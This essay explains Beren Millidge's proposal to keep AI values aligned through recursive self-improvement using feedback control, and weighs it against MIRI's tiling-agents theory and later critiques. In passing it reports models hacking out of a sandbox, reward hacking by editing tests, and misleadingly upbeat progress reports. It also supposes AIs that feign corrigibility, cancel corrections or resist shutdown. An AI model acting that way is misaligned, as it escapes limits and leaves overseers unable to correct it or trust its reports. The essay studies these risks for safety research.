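# Beren Millidge on Keeping AI Aligned Through Recursive Self-Improvement by Feedback Control

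## What Millidge proposed in February 2025

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system improves itself or builds its successor, and the improved system then does the same. The idea goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good. As Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

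RSI complicates AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems aim at what people intend, because each round of improvement can change a system's aims as well as its abilities. A change in aims is called value drift. Even if developers check the first system carefully, many rounds later they might have a system whose aims nobody has checked.

On 5 February 2025, Beren Millidge proposed in *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* that developers measure a system's values after each round of self-improvement and correct any that have shifted. Millidge cofounded the AI company Zyphra and leads its technical teams. According to his website, he earlier cofounded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, headed research at the alignment company Conjecture, and worked on machine learning and computational neuroscience at Edinburgh and Oxford.

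Millidge's proposal uses terms from control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that deals with keeping systems on course. An open-loop process follows a fixed plan without taking measurements. Feedback control, or closed-loop control, repeatedly measures how far a system is from its target and acts to reduce the gap. In a room with a thermostat, for example, the chosen temperature is the set-point, the thermometer is the sensor, and the heater is the actuator, which moves the room back towards the set-point. In Millidge's proposal, the set-point is an aligned state of the AI. The sensors are tests of the model's behaviour and interpretability methods, which researchers use to try to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal activity. The actuators are further training and other ways of altering the model.

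Full RSI had not arrived by late 2026, though parts of it had. In a report commissioned by the AI company Anthropic, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen in one year by about as much as they would previously have risen in two. It attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty" (quoted in Salvaggio). Fortune (2026) reported that people at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. More than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. People can therefore still measure and correct between rounds, as the proposal requires.

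### Why the danger grows as models keep learning

Millidge's argument starts from a change in how developers build AI. In pretraining, a network learns to predict a large body of existing data, most of it written by people. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system acts and receives a score, and training strengthens the behavior that raised the score. When the learning is online, the system's own actions produce the data it learns from next. Continual learning continues this process after release, and recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the extreme case of the same trend.

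This builds on a distinction that Millidge drew in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written while he was at Conjecture. A direct optimizer works out the best answer afresh in each situation. Given a situation *s*, it searches for the action *a* that maximizes some value *U*(*s*, *a*). The standard example is a chess program that searches the tree of possible moves and picks the best one. An amortized optimizer is trained beforehand by fitting a function *f* to many pairs of problems and solutions, so a new problem requires only one quick evaluation of *f*(*s*). It is called amortized because the computation used in training is spread over many later uses. A language model that has only been pretrained is an amortized optimizer.

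The two differ in how far their behaviour can stray. Given enough computation, a tree search can arrive at a strategy unlike anything the program has done before. An amortized system depends on how well its network generalises, and its behaviour tends to stay near its training data. Extra computation goes into modelling that data more closely, which should make the system safer if the data contain little unsafe behaviour. Millidge allowed that training an amortized system might instead produce a network that searches internally, in which case developers would overestimate its safety.

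Real systems increasingly combine the two. In AlphaGo, which plays Go, a learned network proposes promising moves and a search improves on them. Such systems can then train the network on the search results, creating a small self-improving loop. In a March 2024 comment, Millidge wrote that AI was heading towards such hybrids and that this was "where most of the danger lies", compared with simply scaling up generative models.

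Two months after the RSI post, Millidge's *Preliminary Thoughts On Reward Hacking* (2025) applied the same reasoning to RL. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, for instance by editing the tests that a program is supposed to pass. Millidge argued that a pretrained model generalises only a short distance from human behaviour, while an RL agent generates its own data and can explore strategies far from that behaviour. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (August 2026), he judged that the problem had grown substantially worse with scale, "as predicted". He cited an incident in which OpenAI models hacked their way out of a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and into outside services that might hold the answers to their tasks. This supports the first step of his argument, that RL can pull models away from their pretrained behaviour,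 but it is not evidence that deviations compound from one round of self-improvement to the next.

Continual learning also creates a timing problem. Developers apply the usual alignment methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, before they release a model. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) pointed out that many of these techniques assume a single static base model and do not suit one that keeps changing. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, likewise criticise treating AI systems as frozen artefacts. They note that memory features are already widely used, while changing a model's weights (its learned numerical parameters) after deployment is still a research topic.

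*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways in which a model's values might shift after release:

- The model may learn on the job from situations that nobody selected with alignment in mind, much as people paid by the billable hour can become less honest about their time.
- It may reflect on conflicts among its goals and reorganise them around some simpler principle.
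- Values may spread between copies of a model through a shared memory.

Developers would then learn less from pre-release tests about the model that people actually use. According to the essay, all of these risks are much lower where updates are limited in size and stored as readable text. Its argument, like Millidge's, is mostly conceptual, but it gives a reason to expect drift well before full RSI.

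### The rocket that nobody steers

Millidge makes the central argument by imagining a world that has large rockets but no concept of feedback control. Its engineers plan to reach Mars by calculating the exact launch angle and letting the rocket coast. Atmospheric turbulence and small fluctuations in thrust push the rocket slightly off course, and over the distance to Mars this error grows until the rocket misses by millions of kilometres.

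Better calculation would not help, because the disturbances happen after the engineers have fixed the angle and nobody can know them in advance. The physicists of this imagined world conclude that targeted spaceflight is impossible, since Mars is so small compared with the rest of space that a rocket could reach it only by accident. Some offer proofs that any uncertainty at launch must grow exponentially, so humanity can never leave its planet.

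Millidge argues that these physicists' reasoning holds only for rockets that cannot steer. Real spacecraft have sensors that detect deviations and thrusters that correct them, so their designers don't need to know in advance which deviations will occur. Similarly, a driver who planned every turn of the wheel on the way to work and then closed their eyes would soon crash, however good the plan.

In the analogy, the launch angle stands for the values that developers give an AI system before RSI begins, turbulence for whatever self-improvement does to those values, and Mars for the small region of acceptable values among all possible ones. Millidge agrees with classic alignment theory that relying on very precise initial values alone is "almost certainly doomed". But he rejects the premise that nobody can steer a system's values after RSI begins. He thinks the older theory, developed mainly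 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), either assumed this premise or never examined it.

### Drift and correction in numbers

The post contains no equations, but a one-number illustration, which is not Millidge's, makes the argument concrete. Let *x* be a model's deviation from the set-point, with zero meaning perfect alignment, and suppose that each round of self-improvement enlarges the deviation by 20%:

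*x*(next) = 1.2 *x*

A starting deviation of 0.01 then grows to 0.01 × 1.2⁵⁰, or about 91, after 50 rounds. Making the initial deviation ten times smaller delays this outcome by only about 13 rounds. If each round also adds a random shock with a standard deviation of 0.1, even a model that starts with zero deviation has a typical deviation of roughly 1,400 after 50 rounds.

Now let the developers measure *x* in every round and apply a correction of 0.7*x*:

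*x*(next) = 1.2 *x* − 0.7 *x* = 0.5 *x*

The deviation halves each round, so a deviation of 1 falls below 0.001 in ten rounds. With the same random shocks, the model never settles exactly on target, but feedback keeps the deviation bounded by preventing errors from accumulating. The long-run variance *s*² satisfies *s*² = 0.25*s*² + 0.01, which gives a spread *s* of about 0.12.

Nobody has measured a growth rate of this kind for an AI system's values, and values may not reduce to one number or change smoothly. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal discuss the assumption that deviations accumulate in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* They propose an "Alignment Drift Hypothesis", that an initially aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, though they do not think it always holds. Their hypothesis also covers modifications that select for alignment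 using fixed and unreliable metrics. The arithmetic above leaves out that case because it assumes the developers can measure *x* exactly.

### Three advantages of feedback

The most important advantage of feedback control for Millidge's case is that it makes a system less sensitive to its starting point. Control tends to erase the small initial differences that uncontrolled complex systems tend to magnify. Developers would then need a sensible set of initial values, not a perfect one, and could use feedback to keep the system inside a stable, aligned region. Millidge thinks decently aligned models already exist and suggests that Anthropic's Claude may start close enough. This is his judgement of early 2025 models, and he does not measure how wide the safe region is or where Claude lies in relation to it.

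He concedes that some starting errors are too large to correct, such as launching a rocket pointed straight at the ground. The same is true in the one-number model if the correction is limited. If developers can remove at most 1 unit of deviation per round, any deviation above 5 grows by more than they can remove, so it keeps growing and they can never correct it.

Feedback control also works even with a poor model of the system. Engineers often use PID controllers, which need no detailed theory of the system they control. A PID controller's output is the sum of three terms, one proportional to the present deviation from the set-point, one to the deviation accumulated over time (the integral), and one to its rate of change (the derivative). Close to the set-point, even complicated dynamics look roughly linear, so simple approximations work. Millidge describes a self-sustaining loop in which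 control keeps the system near the set-point, where it remains simple enough to control.

In the numerical example, suppose the developers believe that deviations grow by 20% a round when the true figure is 40%. Their correction of 0.7*x* still shrinks the deviation by 30% a round, but reducing it from 1 to 0.001 takes 20 rounds instead of the ten they expected. If the true growth rate is above 70%, the deviation grows despite the correction. The developers can therefore be badly wrong about the dynamics and still succeed, but only up to a limit, which nobody yet knows for RSI.

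The remaining advantage is that controllers are often much simpler than what they control. A thermostat can regulate a building's temperature even though heat flows through the building in complicated ways. A PID controller can balance a pole on a moving cart with far less computation than simulating the pole would take. More speculatively, Millidge cites hunger and thirst as simple feedback signals that govern the behaviour of complex animals fairly well. He concludes that people, helped by comparatively "dumb" AI systems, might control far more intelligent ones. The examples carry over only in part, because a capable AI, unlike heat or a pole, might understand the correction and work against it. His plan therefore requires a cooperative system at the outset.

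### What the loop would need

Feedback control works only if its parts exist, and Millidge puts four questions that he regards as obvious and still unanswered:

1. What are the sensors? Developers have complete access to a model's weights, activations and code, but turning that access into knowledge of its values will probably take significant advances in interpretability.
2. What are the actuators? Candidates include further training, model editing and activation steering, which shifts a network's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs. Together they must be able to correct every way in which values can vary.
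3. What is the target? Someone has to define the aligned state, and the deviation from it, precisely enough to compute. Each actuator must also push reliably in a known direction.
4. How long is the delay between a deviation and its correction? A long delay can make a controllable system uncontrollable, though developers may be able to pause an AI between rounds.

Millidge draws a research programme from these questions. He proposes that developers start with a model that is well aligned and corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction or shutdown, so that it helps the controller or at least does not oppose it. They should build varied sensors that detect as many independent kinds of value change as possible and run quickly compared with a round of recursive self-improvement. They also need well-understood actuators that work at least as fast as the process they correct. Finally, they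 should use theory and experiments to learn roughly how values shift during self-improvement.

Millidge wrote this programme for a single AI system going through RSI. He left open whether self-improvement would take that form or spread slowly across many systems, and he considered a general halt to AI progress very unlikely. He wanted researchers to try every part of the programme first on less powerful systems and on toy models of RSI.

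## Guaranteeing values in advance or correcting them along the way

Most of the theory that Millidge criticises comes from MIRI, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky cofounded. In the early 2010s its researchers asked how an AI could rewrite itself many times without losing its goals. They turned to mathematical proof because even tiny risks add up when a system changes itself often enough.

### Small risks over a billion changes

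Suppose each self-modification has a probability *p* of damaging the AI's goals, independently of how earlier modifications went. The chance that *N* modifications all leave the goals intact is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *p* is one in a billion and the AI modifies itself a billion times, the total risk is 63%. If *p* is one in a hundred million, failure is almost certain. To keep the total risk below 1%, *p* would have to be about one in a hundred billion.

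Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, concluded that a safe design must not carry a significant independent risk at each step. He thought statistical testing unsuitable for any change that could damage the way an AI represents or interprets its goals, because it would require too many trials. To establish with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a hundred billion, testers would need about 300 billion trials without a failure.

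A proof has no such failure rate, because if its axioms are true, its conclusion is true however many times the AI modifies itself. Yudkowsky thought proofs might be feasible because an AI's early self-modifications would take place inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable. He proposed them only for certain kinds of modification at some stages of development, and he denied that the purpose was to feel absolutely safe.

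### Agents that must trust their successors

MIRI's researchers used the term "tiling agents" for agents that build similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which then do the same, like a pattern repeating across a tiled floor. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *tiling agents* asks how the original agent can trust its descendants to keep goals similar to its own. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the question using agents that reason by formal proof. The difficulty they met arises in four steps:

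1. The first agent, A₁, acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. Building a successor is an action, so A₁ needs a proof that its successor, A₂, will be safe.
2. A₂ will be more capable, so A₁ cannot work out in advance everything A₂ will do. It needs a general argument: A₂ follows the same rule and acts only on proofs of safety, so whatever A₂ does will be safe.
3. That argument assumes that everything A₂ proves is true. If both agents use the same proof system, A₁ has to prove that its own proof system is sound.
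4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out. If a proof system that can handle basic arithmetic proves "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P* itself. A system that proved this for every *P* would therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

As a result, A₁ cannot use this argument to approve even a trivially altered copy of itself, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. A₁ could still approve a successor with a strictly weaker proof system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

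In 2013, critics suggested that A₁ could avoid the problem by checking its successor's code line by line, as existing software verification tools do, since an AI could restrict itself to modifications that are easy to verify. Defenders of the research replied that line-by-line checking would not work for a long chain of successors. The millionth AI would be built by a far more capable machine, using design principles that neither people nor A₁ understand. Anyone approving A₁ would therefore have to rely on the general argument that each generation builds only safe successors.

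Critics also noted that people reason about their own future behaviour without running into Löb's theorem. In reply, the defenders imagined a person whose brain has been copied into a computer and who makes billions of small changes to it. Using careful but ordinary reasoning, the person would either end up with very different values or stop early for lack of confidence.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff only partly removed the obstacle. They found technical ways around it for agents that reason in formal logic, and extended these to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows. They described their extension to uncertain environments as very crude. They left open how a self-modifying agent should make decisions if it reasons with probabilities or has limited computing power.

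One commenter on the 2013 announcement doubted that the work would matter, since it modelled self-improvement in only one of a vast number of ways. The commenter argued that one could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own scoring rules. Yudkowsky replied that research has to start somewhere, and that a precise model at least lets people state exactly what it cannot do. The commenter's doubt looks stronger now, because developers change today's models by training, and nobody has written those models' goals down as a formula that a machine could prove anything about.

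Tiling research has continued, with more emphasis on probability than on proof. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* describes a theorem by Abram Demski, a longtime researcher on the subject, with Hsia and Rapoport. Under this theorem, an agent that uses updateless decision theory, and so judges every choice by its original beliefs, never strictly prefers a modified version of itself to its current one. The theorem assumes that the agent's initial probabilities are consistent and that it is logically omniscient, meaning that it already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. No real system is logically omniscient. The follow-up work replaces this condition with a weaker requirement on how the agent learns logical facts, and allows another assumption to fail by an amount that averages out to zero over time.

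These theorems are about reflective stability. An agent is reflectively stable with respect to some trait, such as its goals, if it chooses to keep that trait when it can rewrite itself. The mathematics does not depend on whether the goals are good.

### What catching errors changes

The compounding argument treats every failure as permanent. Critics also objected to this in 2013, arguing that someone might find a bug in the first design by the time of the fourth or tenth. Others answered that a bug in the part of the AI that decides on modifications might never be found, for instance because it makes the AI mislabel bugs. They added that repairs would restore the intended goal only if something directed them towards that goal. An AI can learn what its designers wanted without caring about it, just as it can learn the mass of the Moon.

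This exchange concerned an AI that repairs itself. In Millidge's plan, people steer the AI from outside, which could make lasting damage to its goals much less likely. If, for example, each round of self-improvement has a 5% chance of damaging the AI's goals, the chance of at least one failure over 20 rounds is 64%. If checks catch and repair 90% of failures in the round where they occur, the risk per round falls to 0.5%, and the total over 20 rounds falls to 9.5%.

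Over 1,000 rounds, however, the same checks leave a total risk of 99%. To reduce that to 10%, they would have to catch about 99.8% of failures. Checking therefore helps most when there are few rounds, as there would be if each round meant training a new model over weeks or months. Yudkowsky's argument concerned a billion rapid changes, so checking would not have reassured him.

These figures still depend on the assumption that a failure missed once can never be repaired. Suppose instead that the developers check again after every round and have a fresh 90% chance of catching any damage still present. The chance that the AI's goals are damaged after any given check then settles at about 0.55% instead of continuing to rise with more rounds.

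Millidge's case therefore depends on failures remaining repairable. If one undetected failure can leave people unable to make corrections, feedback only delays disaster. Repeated checks also need to be at least partly independent, because a test that cannot detect a certain kind of damage will miss it every time.

The failures may not be independent either, which can make the total risk lower or higher than the simple formula suggests. If a design either has a dangerous flaw or does not, the total risk can never exceed the probability that the flaw exists, and each round without a failure is evidence against it. If developers initially think a flaw is 50% likely, and the flaw would cause failure in 5% of rounds, then 50 such rounds reduce their estimate to about 7%. This kind of testing would miss a flaw that rarely causes failures, or one that appears only once the AI is more capable.

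The risk per round might also fall as the AI gets better at checking its own modifications. If the risk started at 5% and halved every round, the total risk would stay below 10% no matter how many rounds there were. Nobody knows whether real risks would fall like this or rise.

### Did the older theory overlook feedback?

Millidge blames the pessimism of classic alignment theory on either a failure to consider feedback control or an implicit assumption that it is impossible during recursive self-improvement. The first explanation is mistaken. *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (MIRI, 2018), a fictional dialogue published more than six years before Millidge's post, uses much the same picture of a rocket, and its characters discuss steering at length.

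In the dialogue, Beth works at the "Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute", in a world that has aeroplanes but no theory of orbits. Alfonso, a sceptic, sees no need for her mathematics because he thinks a pilot can aim at the Moon, keep it in view and steer back whenever the craft goes off course. Beth replies that her institute is "definitely not" proposing a launch so exact that nobody needs to steer afterwards. She worries that nobody can yet describe any path that leads to the Moon, and that the right path may not involve pointing the rocket at the Moon, in which case a pilot who steers towards it will miss.

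Beth's institute therefore studies how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. This is the "tiling positions" problem, which stands for tiling agents. Beth does not expect anyone to travel by cannon, but she hopes that someone who can prove that a rocket would reach the Moon through a perfect vacuum could then add steering jets and get there in practice. On this view, theory comes first because steering depends on it. A reader of the LessWrong copy of Millidge's post similarly objected that nobody knows the relevant "physics" of self-improvement, so nobody can say what a good course looks like.

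Beth also fears that steering fins may stop working high above the Earth. A pilot already on a good course could still make small corrections, but one who had made a serious mistake could not turn round. This is close to the second charge, though Beth openly raises the failure of steering as a concern rather than silently assuming it. Her concern also resembles Millidge's concession that some starting errors are too large to correct.

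By 2019, other alignment researchers had used control theory to argue for feedback. They compared specifying an AI's values once and for all to programming a car to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. Engineers can sometimes guarantee that a machine with feedback will reach its goal despite hostile disturbances of limited size, whereas a plan without feedback can usually be defeated by some disturbance. For AI, the disturbances include changes in what people want as technology and circumstances change, so an AI that acts for a long time needs a way to keep learning what people want.

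The same argument included the caveat that an AI that maximises its current best estimate of what people want has a reason to switch off whatever would change that estimate, because, judged by that estimate, the change would lead to worse actions. Adding a feedback mechanism to such a system would not by itself make it accept the feedback.

Another LessWrong reader found Millidge's proposals reasonable but standard for the site, where people had been raising the same problems for over 15 years while leading AI companies often failed to act on them. Millidge has a better case about emphasis, since MIRI's mathematical work concentrated on agents that keep their goals, and much less on how to measure and adjust the values of a trained network. In a footnote to a May 2026 essay that returns to spaceflight, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that MIRI ever meant to get everything right by pure theory.

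### Spacecraft that steering could not save

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) used examples of real spacecraft to argue that a mission engineers cannot physically reach remains dangerous even if they have a way to correct it. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its designers had built it to receive software updates by radio in case it needed repairs. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to change how the battery discharged. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive another update to fix the mistake, and NASA never regained contact.

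Mars Observer, which NASA launched in 1992 at a cost of $813 million, stopped communicating three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Yudkowsky reports that the best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up during 11 months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted for a course correction. Tests on Earth had not reproduced such a long period of weightlessness.

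Most steered spacecraft do not fail like this, and Yudkowsky accepts that most space probes succeed. But the examples show a gap in Millidge's rocket analogy, which assumes that sensors and thrusters always work. An AI's willingness to accept correction is part of the AI, so a round of training could damage it along with everything else. Developers would then have to repair the AI without its cooperation.

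Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, make a related argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which compares aligning a superintelligence to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, divides AI development into two periods, Before and After. In the first, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist being aligned, and researchers can learn from their mistakes. In the second, an AI could do so if it preferred to. Researchers have to use the first period to develop methods that will work in the second.

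The supplement illustrates the difference with a co-worker named Bob, whom someone is considering making dictator of a country. Making him pretend dictator of a town first would be a poor test, because he would know that the townspeople were watching and could still refuse him the real job. Researchers could try to fool a weak AI into believing it had a real chance to seize power, but an AI they can fool differs from one that can recognise a real chance.

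In control terms, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that sensors and actuators tested in early rounds will keep working in later ones. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that they do not explain why the break between early and later rounds should be so clean. If capabilities rise gradually, each generation of AI might help align a slightly stronger one, and methods that worked on the last generation might need only small changes. Yudkowsky answers that gradual change does not guarantee enough time to learn. German battalions crossed into France one after another in 1940, yet France could not rebuild its defences between one crossing and the next.

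A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay saw this as a disagreement about how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems carries over to stronger ones. That seems right. The comparisons to spacecraft and battalions don't show how much carries over in AI, and neither does Millidge's comparison to thermostats.

### An AI that is misaligned from the start

A further objection, from a reader of the LessWrong copy, is that Millidge answers an argument the pessimists do not make. The reader wrote that they mainly expect the first AI to have the wrong goals already, rather than fearing that a nearly aligned AI's small errors will grow from one generation to the next. In their view, the first AI accepts correction only because it is too weak to see or carry out a plan that would serve its goals better by getting rid of people. As its successors grow more capable, they keep the wrong goals and stop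 accepting correction. The reader did not share this pessimism and agreed that feedback deserved more attention.

If an AI drifts gradually, developers with good sensors can see a small deviation grow and have time to respond. But an AI that behaves well only because it is weak may show no deviation in its behaviour until it is strong enough to resist correction. In that case, it would pass every round of behavioural tests up to that point, and the developers would correct nothing.

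The word "corrigible" can describe both an AI that accepts correction because of its values and one that accepts it because it has no better option. Millidge's feedback loop depends on the first kind, since only that kind can be expected to keep cooperating as it becomes more capable.

Feedback can still help despite this objection. Developers might find the wrong goals early by examining a model's internal activity, and retrain the model while it is still too weak to resist. But they would be searching for a large, hidden error, which is harder than keeping a well-aligned model near its set-point.

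### Stable values can help or hinder correction

Although Millidge rejects fixing an AI's values in advance, his plan also relies on reflective stability. He writes that "A well-aligned AI wants to maintain its alignment", and expects such an AI to help the controller or at least not to work against it. It should also accept being paused between rounds. This is a weaker form of the hope behind tiling agents, since the AI doesn't have to prove that its successors are safe. People will check them, but the AI must want the checks to succeed.

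The same tendency would make a misaligned AI harder to correct, because it would have a reason to oppose a controller that would change its bad values. Even an AI with mostly good values could cause trouble if it defended its remaining errors as firmly as its good values. Millidge's approach therefore requires an AI that preserves its willingness to be corrected more firmly than its current values.

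The one-number model of drift can be extended to show what is at stake. In that model, each round enlarges a deviation *x* by 20%, and developers then apply a correction of 0.7*x*. Suppose now that the AI cancels part of the correction, and that the share it cancels is equal to *x*, up to a maximum of 1:

*x*(next) = 1.2 *x* − 0.7 *x*(1 − *x*) = 0.5 *x* + 0.7 *x*²

The deviation shrinks towards zero if it starts below about 0.71 and grows if it starts above that. An AI that starts with a deviation of 0.6 moves to about 0.55 after one round and keeps improving, while one that starts at 0.8 moves to about 0.85 and keeps getting worse.

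Greater capability could move the boundary. If a more capable AI cancels a share of 2*x* instead of *x*, the boundary falls to about 0.36. Developers could then correct an AI with a deviation of 0.5 while it was weak but not once it was strong, even though its values had not changed. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate two questions that the rocket analogy does not distinguish. The first is how far from the target a model starts, and the second is how quickly its power to resist grows compared with the developers' power to correct it. Millidge's optimism about models such as Claude mainly concerns the first question, and MIRI's pessimism concerns both.

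## Setting the target and measuring deviation from it

Millidge's loop needs a target precise enough to compute and sensors that measure how far a model is from it. In an older LessWrong comment, posted as beren, he wrote that it was extremely hard, and perhaps close to impossible, to express human values as a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome. But he thought language models already represented those values well, having learned them from human writing. If so, a trained model could estimate how far a behaviour departs from human values without anyone having to write the formula.

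The target can also be a region instead of a single point. Millidge writes of an "aligned region", so developers would only have to correct a model that left the region or came close to its edge, though they would still need to know where the edge is. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* doubted that the relevant properties of an AI change smoothly, as control theory often assumes. A small modification might greatly change what an AI does, and past trends may be a poor guide once a model crosses some threshold of capability.

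### Choosing the set-point

One candidate for the target is a written constitution, a document that describes how developers want a model to behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude encourages it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, as cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A constitution can stay the same while models change, but it does not provide a numerical measure of deviation. A person or another AI has to judge how far each answer departs from the text, and two judges can read the same general phrase differently.

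Scores on a fixed set of tests are easier to use because developers can run the same tests after every round and compare the results. But Quintin Pope, who set out a research agenda with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler on AIs that improve other AIs, pointed out that each test set usually measures one trait, such as how readily a model produces toxic text, so developers must already know which traits to worry about.

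Developers could also compare each model with the one before it, without having to define good values. Pope and his co-workers proposed sampling many simulated conversations from both models, sorting the texts into groups by topic and attitude, and having another model label the groups. If 90% of the texts in a group labelled "positive statements about geese" came from the newer model, training had probably made it more positive about geese. This method could reveal changes that nobody thought to test for.

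Using the previous model as the set-point has a serious flaw, however, because the set-point then moves every round. Suppose developers approve any round that changes the model by less than 0.1, and each round shifts it by 0.05 in the same direction. Every round passes, yet after 40 rounds the model is 2 units from where it began. Changes in random directions also add up, though more slowly. If their typical size is 0.05, the model's typical distance from its starting point after 100 rounds is 0.5.

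Pope gives a reason to expect successive changes to go in the same direction. Suppose a model slightly biased against some group of people filters the training data for its successor, removing texts it rates as implausible. It will tend to remove favourable texts about that group, so its successor will be more biased and will remove even more of them.

Measuring every model against the first one makes the accumulated change visible, but it also treats the first model's flaws as correct and counts any improvement on its values as an error. The candidates therefore work better together than alone. Developers can state what they want in a constitution, use tests for regular measurements, and compare new models with both the first model and the latest one to help detect changes that the tests miss.

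### Why reading the weights is not enough

In control theory, a system is observable if engineers can work out its complete internal state from its outputs over time. This doesn't always require a sensor for each part of the state. Suppose a model's honesty deviates from its target by *h* and its desire for power by *p*, and developers can test only honesty. If each deviation grows by 20% a round without affecting the other, no series of honesty readings will reveal *p*. Corrections based on those readings will shrink *h* but have no effect on *p*, which will grow from 0.01 to more than 1 in 26 rounds.

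Now suppose that the desire for power also makes the model less honest. Before any correction,

*h*(next) = 1.2 *h* + 0.3 *p*

If the honesty readings in two successive rounds are 0.10 and 0.18, developers can work out *p*. Ordinary growth would have raised *h* only to 0.12, so *p* must have added the other 0.06, which means *p* was 0.2. This calculation requires knowing how strongly one trait affects the other, and nobody knows that for the values of a real model.

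Full access to a model's weights and activations does not solve this problem, because developers care about what the model would do in new situations, and why, rather than the particular values of its weights. The deviation they want to control is some function *V*(*w*) of the weights *w*, and they do not know *V*. Interpretability research can be understood as an attempt to find useful parts of *V*.

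### Would a good measure make control theory unnecessary?

Another commenter on the LessWrong copy argued that Millidge's framework skips the hard part of alignment, because the target is vague and nobody can reliably tell how close a model is to it. Engineers need control theory when they can influence a system only through limited actuators. If developers could measure a model's deviation from the target, the commenter wrote, they could simply change the weights by following a gradient, which shows how to adjust each weight to reduce that deviation. If the measure were imperfect, they would run into Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people optimise for it. Feedback control would not help, since "controllers are only as good as the feedback you send them".

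A calculation shows how much Goodhart's law can inflate an apparent improvement in alignment. Suppose developers make 100 candidate versions of a model and keep the one with the best alignment score. Suppose also that the score is the sum of true alignment and an independent random error, each with a standard deviation of 1. The winner will score about 3.5 above average, but only about 1.8 of that will be true alignment, and the rest will be error that the selection process favored.

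The commenter is right that control theory cannot supply the missing measure, but it would still be useful if developers had a good one. Following a gradient is a feedback process, in which a computer measures an error, takes a step and measures again. Many tests give a score without showing which weights to change. A model that reached the target might not stay there, because the next round of self-improvement could move it. Developers would still have to decide how often and how strongly to correct it.

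### Few dimensions, imperfect judges

In later comments, Millidge suggested that values might vary in only a few ways, which would make them easier to measure. His evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one bad thing, such as writing bad code, also leads it to do others, such as giving false medical advice or supporting Hitler. Researchers often find that one or a few directions in the model's internal activity control this behaviour. A direction is a combination of activity across many units, and researchers can express its strength as a single number.

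Millidge imagined applying principal component analysis to people's judgements of how good different actions are. This technique finds the combinations of variables that account for most of the variation in a data set. He guessed that fewer than ten components would account for a very large share of the variation in these judgements, with general goodness as the first. He also hoped for "emergent alignment", in which training a model to be good in many respects makes it good in others.

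If this is right, a modest number of sensors could cover much of what matters. But the directions that explain most of the variation in ordinary judgements may not include the most dangerous ones. For example, a willingness to resist shutdown might rarely affect a model's answers but still determine how the whole process ends. A model can also represent goodness accurately without acting on it, so a sensor that measures its concept of goodness may not measure its aims.

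Millidge also acknowledges that models can exploit the judges that people build. The rules of chess determine who has won, but most real tasks have no such rules, so developers rely on human judgement together with a trained judge, which may accept some answers that a person would reject. A model in training can find those answers, so in his words the judge can be "adversarially optimised against". People ultimately have to decide whether an answer is good, and their time costs more than computation.

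Millidge once left an AI working on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, for most of a weekend. It kept reporting promising new approaches, and he began to suspect only after a day that it was going in circles. Without a deep background in the subject, he found it hard to tell whether it was. People judging the values of a system that knows more than they do would face the same difficulty.

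### An early attempt to measure drift

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, built a system that measures drift over repeated self-improvement. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, 189 tasks, split evenly among coding, school mathematics, and questions that test whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The model answered a task, the system evaluated the answer and wrote a prompt for improving it, and the model tried again, for up to 20 cycles.

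The researchers compared each answer with the model's original one, which avoids the problem of a moving set-point. Their Goal Drift Index combines four kinds of change:

index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution of answers + 0.21 × format + 0.12 × vocabulary

They used 18 calibration tasks, with three cycles each, to choose these weights and a drift limit of 0.44. The system also checked explicit constraints, such as requiring code to be valid and answers to contain no invented facts. It stopped when drift passed the limit, when an answer met none of the constraints, when the risk of losing earlier gains grew too high, or when quality levelled off.

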